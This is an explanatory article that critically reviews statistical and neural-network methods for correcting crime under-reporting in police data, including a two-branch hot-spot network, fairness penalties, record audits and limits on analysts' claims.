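Spatial patterns are more reliable for correcting under-reporting when the event spreads over an area. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) uses this approach for floods in New York. If every block around one with no reports is flooded, that block has probably flooded too. The model recovered the true reporting pattern in partly artificial data. Burglaries can happen on one street and not the next, so reports from neighboring streets are weaker evidence of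 an unreported burglary.

In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) had the narrower aim of finding places where crime might be under-reported. They divided Mexico City into 1,058 hexagons and described each by the hours, weekdays and types of its recorded crimes. They then used a neural network to find 32 similar hexagons for each one and measured how far its profile differed from those of the similar hexagons. They present the 53 most unusual hexagons as places to investigate and state that an unusual profile does not prove under-reporting.

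The five most unusual hexagons all had fewer records than their peers, but this is weak evidence of missing crime. Each had only 32 to 45 records over about nine years, just above the cut-off of 30, while the average hexagon had about 1,760. A few dozen records spread over 24 hours, seven weekdays and dozens of other features will look odd by chance. The method would also miss a gap that similar hexagons share, as Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues acknowledge.

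### A network with a reporting branch

Wu and Frias-Martinez built the correction into the prediction model itself. They used 2020 records from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago to predict which census tracts would be crime hot spots the next day, for property and violent crime separately. The network has two branches:

1. The first takes recent crime counts and mobile phone data on people's movements, for the tract and its eight nearest neighbours, and produces a number meant to be the true crime count, y.
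2. The second takes census variables and produces a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the recorded share, π. For property crime the variables are poverty and unemployment. For violent crime there are seven, including poverty, the share of single mothers and the share of foreign-born residents.
3. In training, the network multiplies the two, and the researchers adjust both branches until y × π comes as close as possible to the recorded count.
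4. For prediction, they discard the second branch. A tract is a hot spot if its y is above the city's average that day.

The last step gives the same list of hot spots even if the network gets every recorded share wrong by the same factor, because y is then wrong by the same factor in every tract. The network only has to get the differences between tracts right.

They compared this network with one that has no correction and one that has a fairness penalty instead. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted hot spots that were right with the share of actual hot spots that the model found, and 1 is a perfect score.

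| City | Property, no correction | Property, penalty | Property, reporting branch | Violent, no correction | Violent, penalty | Violent, reporting branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 0.405 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.410 | 0.372 | 0.366 |
| Minneapolis | 0.543 | 0.538 | 0.444 | 0.331 | 0.213 | 0.287 |
| Austin | 0.576 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.151 |
| Chicago | 0.362 | 0.315 | 0.362 | 0.286 | 0.199 | 0.215 |

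The reporting branch lowered the score in seven of the eight cases and left it unchanged for property crime in Chicago. But it made the predictions fairer by most of the study's measures. Wu and Frias-Martinez compared Black, Hispanic and Asian residents with white residents on four fairness measures in each city, for 48 comparisons per type of crime. The reporting branch narrowed the gap by at least 5% in 69% of the comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime.

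Those percentages show how often results improved but not by how much, and part of the gain comes from a simpler change. A network with neither the correction nor the phone data scored within 0.03 of the corrected network for violent crime in every city. The corrected network was fairer than this plain one in only 54% of comparisons for violent crime and 58% for property crime.

The second branch may not estimate reporting at all, because the model is trained only to make the product of the two branches match recorded crime. Suppose the first branch gives two tracts 10 crimes each, while the records show 8 in the poor tract and 4 in the rich one. The second branch will learn 0.8 and 0.4, and the researchers would conclude that people in the rich tract report half as often. But the poor tract may have twice as much crime, which the first branch missed. Poverty and unemployment could affect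 both crime and reporting, yet Wu and Frias-Martinez allow them to affect only reporting.

Stoner and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake by swapping the variables between the two equations, and the corrected counts were worse than those from a model with no variables. They advise leaving out a variable if there is real doubt about which equation it belongs in. In their own tuberculosis model, unemployment is in the equation for true cases.

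The network is based on evidence that disadvantaged areas report less, so a successful correction should add hot spots there. In the crime results, however, it mostly reduced the share of minority residents who lived in predicted hot spots. This would happen if the second branch had learned high recorded shares for poor tracts because their recorded crime is high. Wu and Frias-Martinez do not compare the learned shares with any survey, so they can't rule this out.

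The accuracy scores can't show whether the correction worked either, because they are based on the same incomplete records. A model that correctly ranked District B above District A would be scored as wrong. A lower score could therefore mean that the correction worked or that it failed, and Wu and Frias-Martinez acknowledge that they have no true counts to score against. Three of their four fairness measures also depend on recorded crime.

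A more informative test hides events that researchers know about. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) uses the other details in each crash report to estimate the share of crashes that involved an animal. To test the method, the researchers relabelled 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the confirmed animal crashes as ordinary ones and compared the estimated gap with the known one. The relabelled crashes stay in the data, so the test is a good model for downgraded crimes, such as robberies filed as thefts, but a poor one for crimes that nobody reported. The Bogotá simulation would be a suitable test for the two-branch network, because the simulation's true crimes and district reporting rates are both known.

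### Penalties for unequal predictions

The fairness penalty in the comparison is applied during training and grows with the gap between the predicted crimes per head for minority residents and for white residents. The network can reduce the penalty by predicting more crime in white areas or less in minority areas, even if those predictions fit the records less well.

The penalty pushes predictions towards equal crime per head without estimating what share of crime is recorded. This would be correct only if crime per head were equal, and national surveys and homicide figures show that it often is not. In a minority district where residents suffer a lot of violence and rarely call the police, the records already understate the problem, and the penalty could lower the prediction further.

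For violent crime, the penalty reduced accuracy more than the reporting branch did in three of the four cities. In Austin, it cut the F1 score from 0.201 to 0.090. The penalty did better on fairness for violent crime, in Austin and elsewhere, and the reporting branch was ahead in only 40% of comparisons. A city might still want a penalty to limit how unevenly software distributes patrols, but that is a policy choice about the burden of policing and doesn't repair the data.

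### Repairs to the records

Departments can also fix some gaps in the records themselves. Independent reviewers who listen to calls can add a missing burglary to the database with its address and date, which no weighting scheme can do. The English inspections raised the national recording rate from about 80% to 95% in a decade, and Washington's police are setting up their own audit office.

Reviews also need samples small enough to be practical for individual districts. Measuring a recording rate between 80% and 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 140 to 250 reported crimes per district, so a city with 20 districts would need at most about 5,000. The equivalent survey of burglary victims would need 31,000 households in each district.

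But a review corrects only the recording rate. A would still look worse than B, because most of that distortion comes from victims in B who never called the police. A department that publishes reviewed figures also has to publish the old and new recording rates, or readers will mistake better recording for a rise in crime.

Automatically matching emergency calls to crime records would cover every call instead of a sample, but missed matches would make recording look worse than it is. If the software fails to link 10% of the calls that did lead to a record, a true recording rate of 90% will look like 81%. If addresses are harder to match in some districts, such as those with large housing blocks, the results will show a difference in policing that does not exist. Reviewers can catch these errors by checking a few hundred unmatched calls by hand.

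Another option is to drop offences that police rarely learn about. If police record at least 70% of an offence in every district, a comparison between two districts can be wrong by at most a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. If the lowest share is 20%, the error can reach a factor of five. Vehicle theft comes closest to the 70% case, while ordinary theft is nearer the 20% case. But a map of stolen cars shows little about assaults at home, and a department that uses it to plan patrols will mainly serve people who own cars.

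Police data can support comparisons between places even if police record a small share of crimes, as long as that share is similar everywhere. Burglary may therefore be safer than robbery for comparing cities with suburbs, because victims report it about equally often in both, although they report a larger share of robberies.

Finally, analysts can limit the claims they make. Moews, who traced two decades of Chicago hot spots, warns of the gap between incident reports and underlying crime. An analyst can also calculate how large that gap would have to be to overturn a finding. District A has 1.29 times as many burglary records as District B, so the ranking is wrong if the share of burglaries that gets recorded is more than 1.29 times as high in A as in B. Rural and urban reporting rates for ordinary theft differ by a factor of 1.54, so a ratio above 1.29 is plausible, and this evidence is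 too weak to justify moving a burglary squad.
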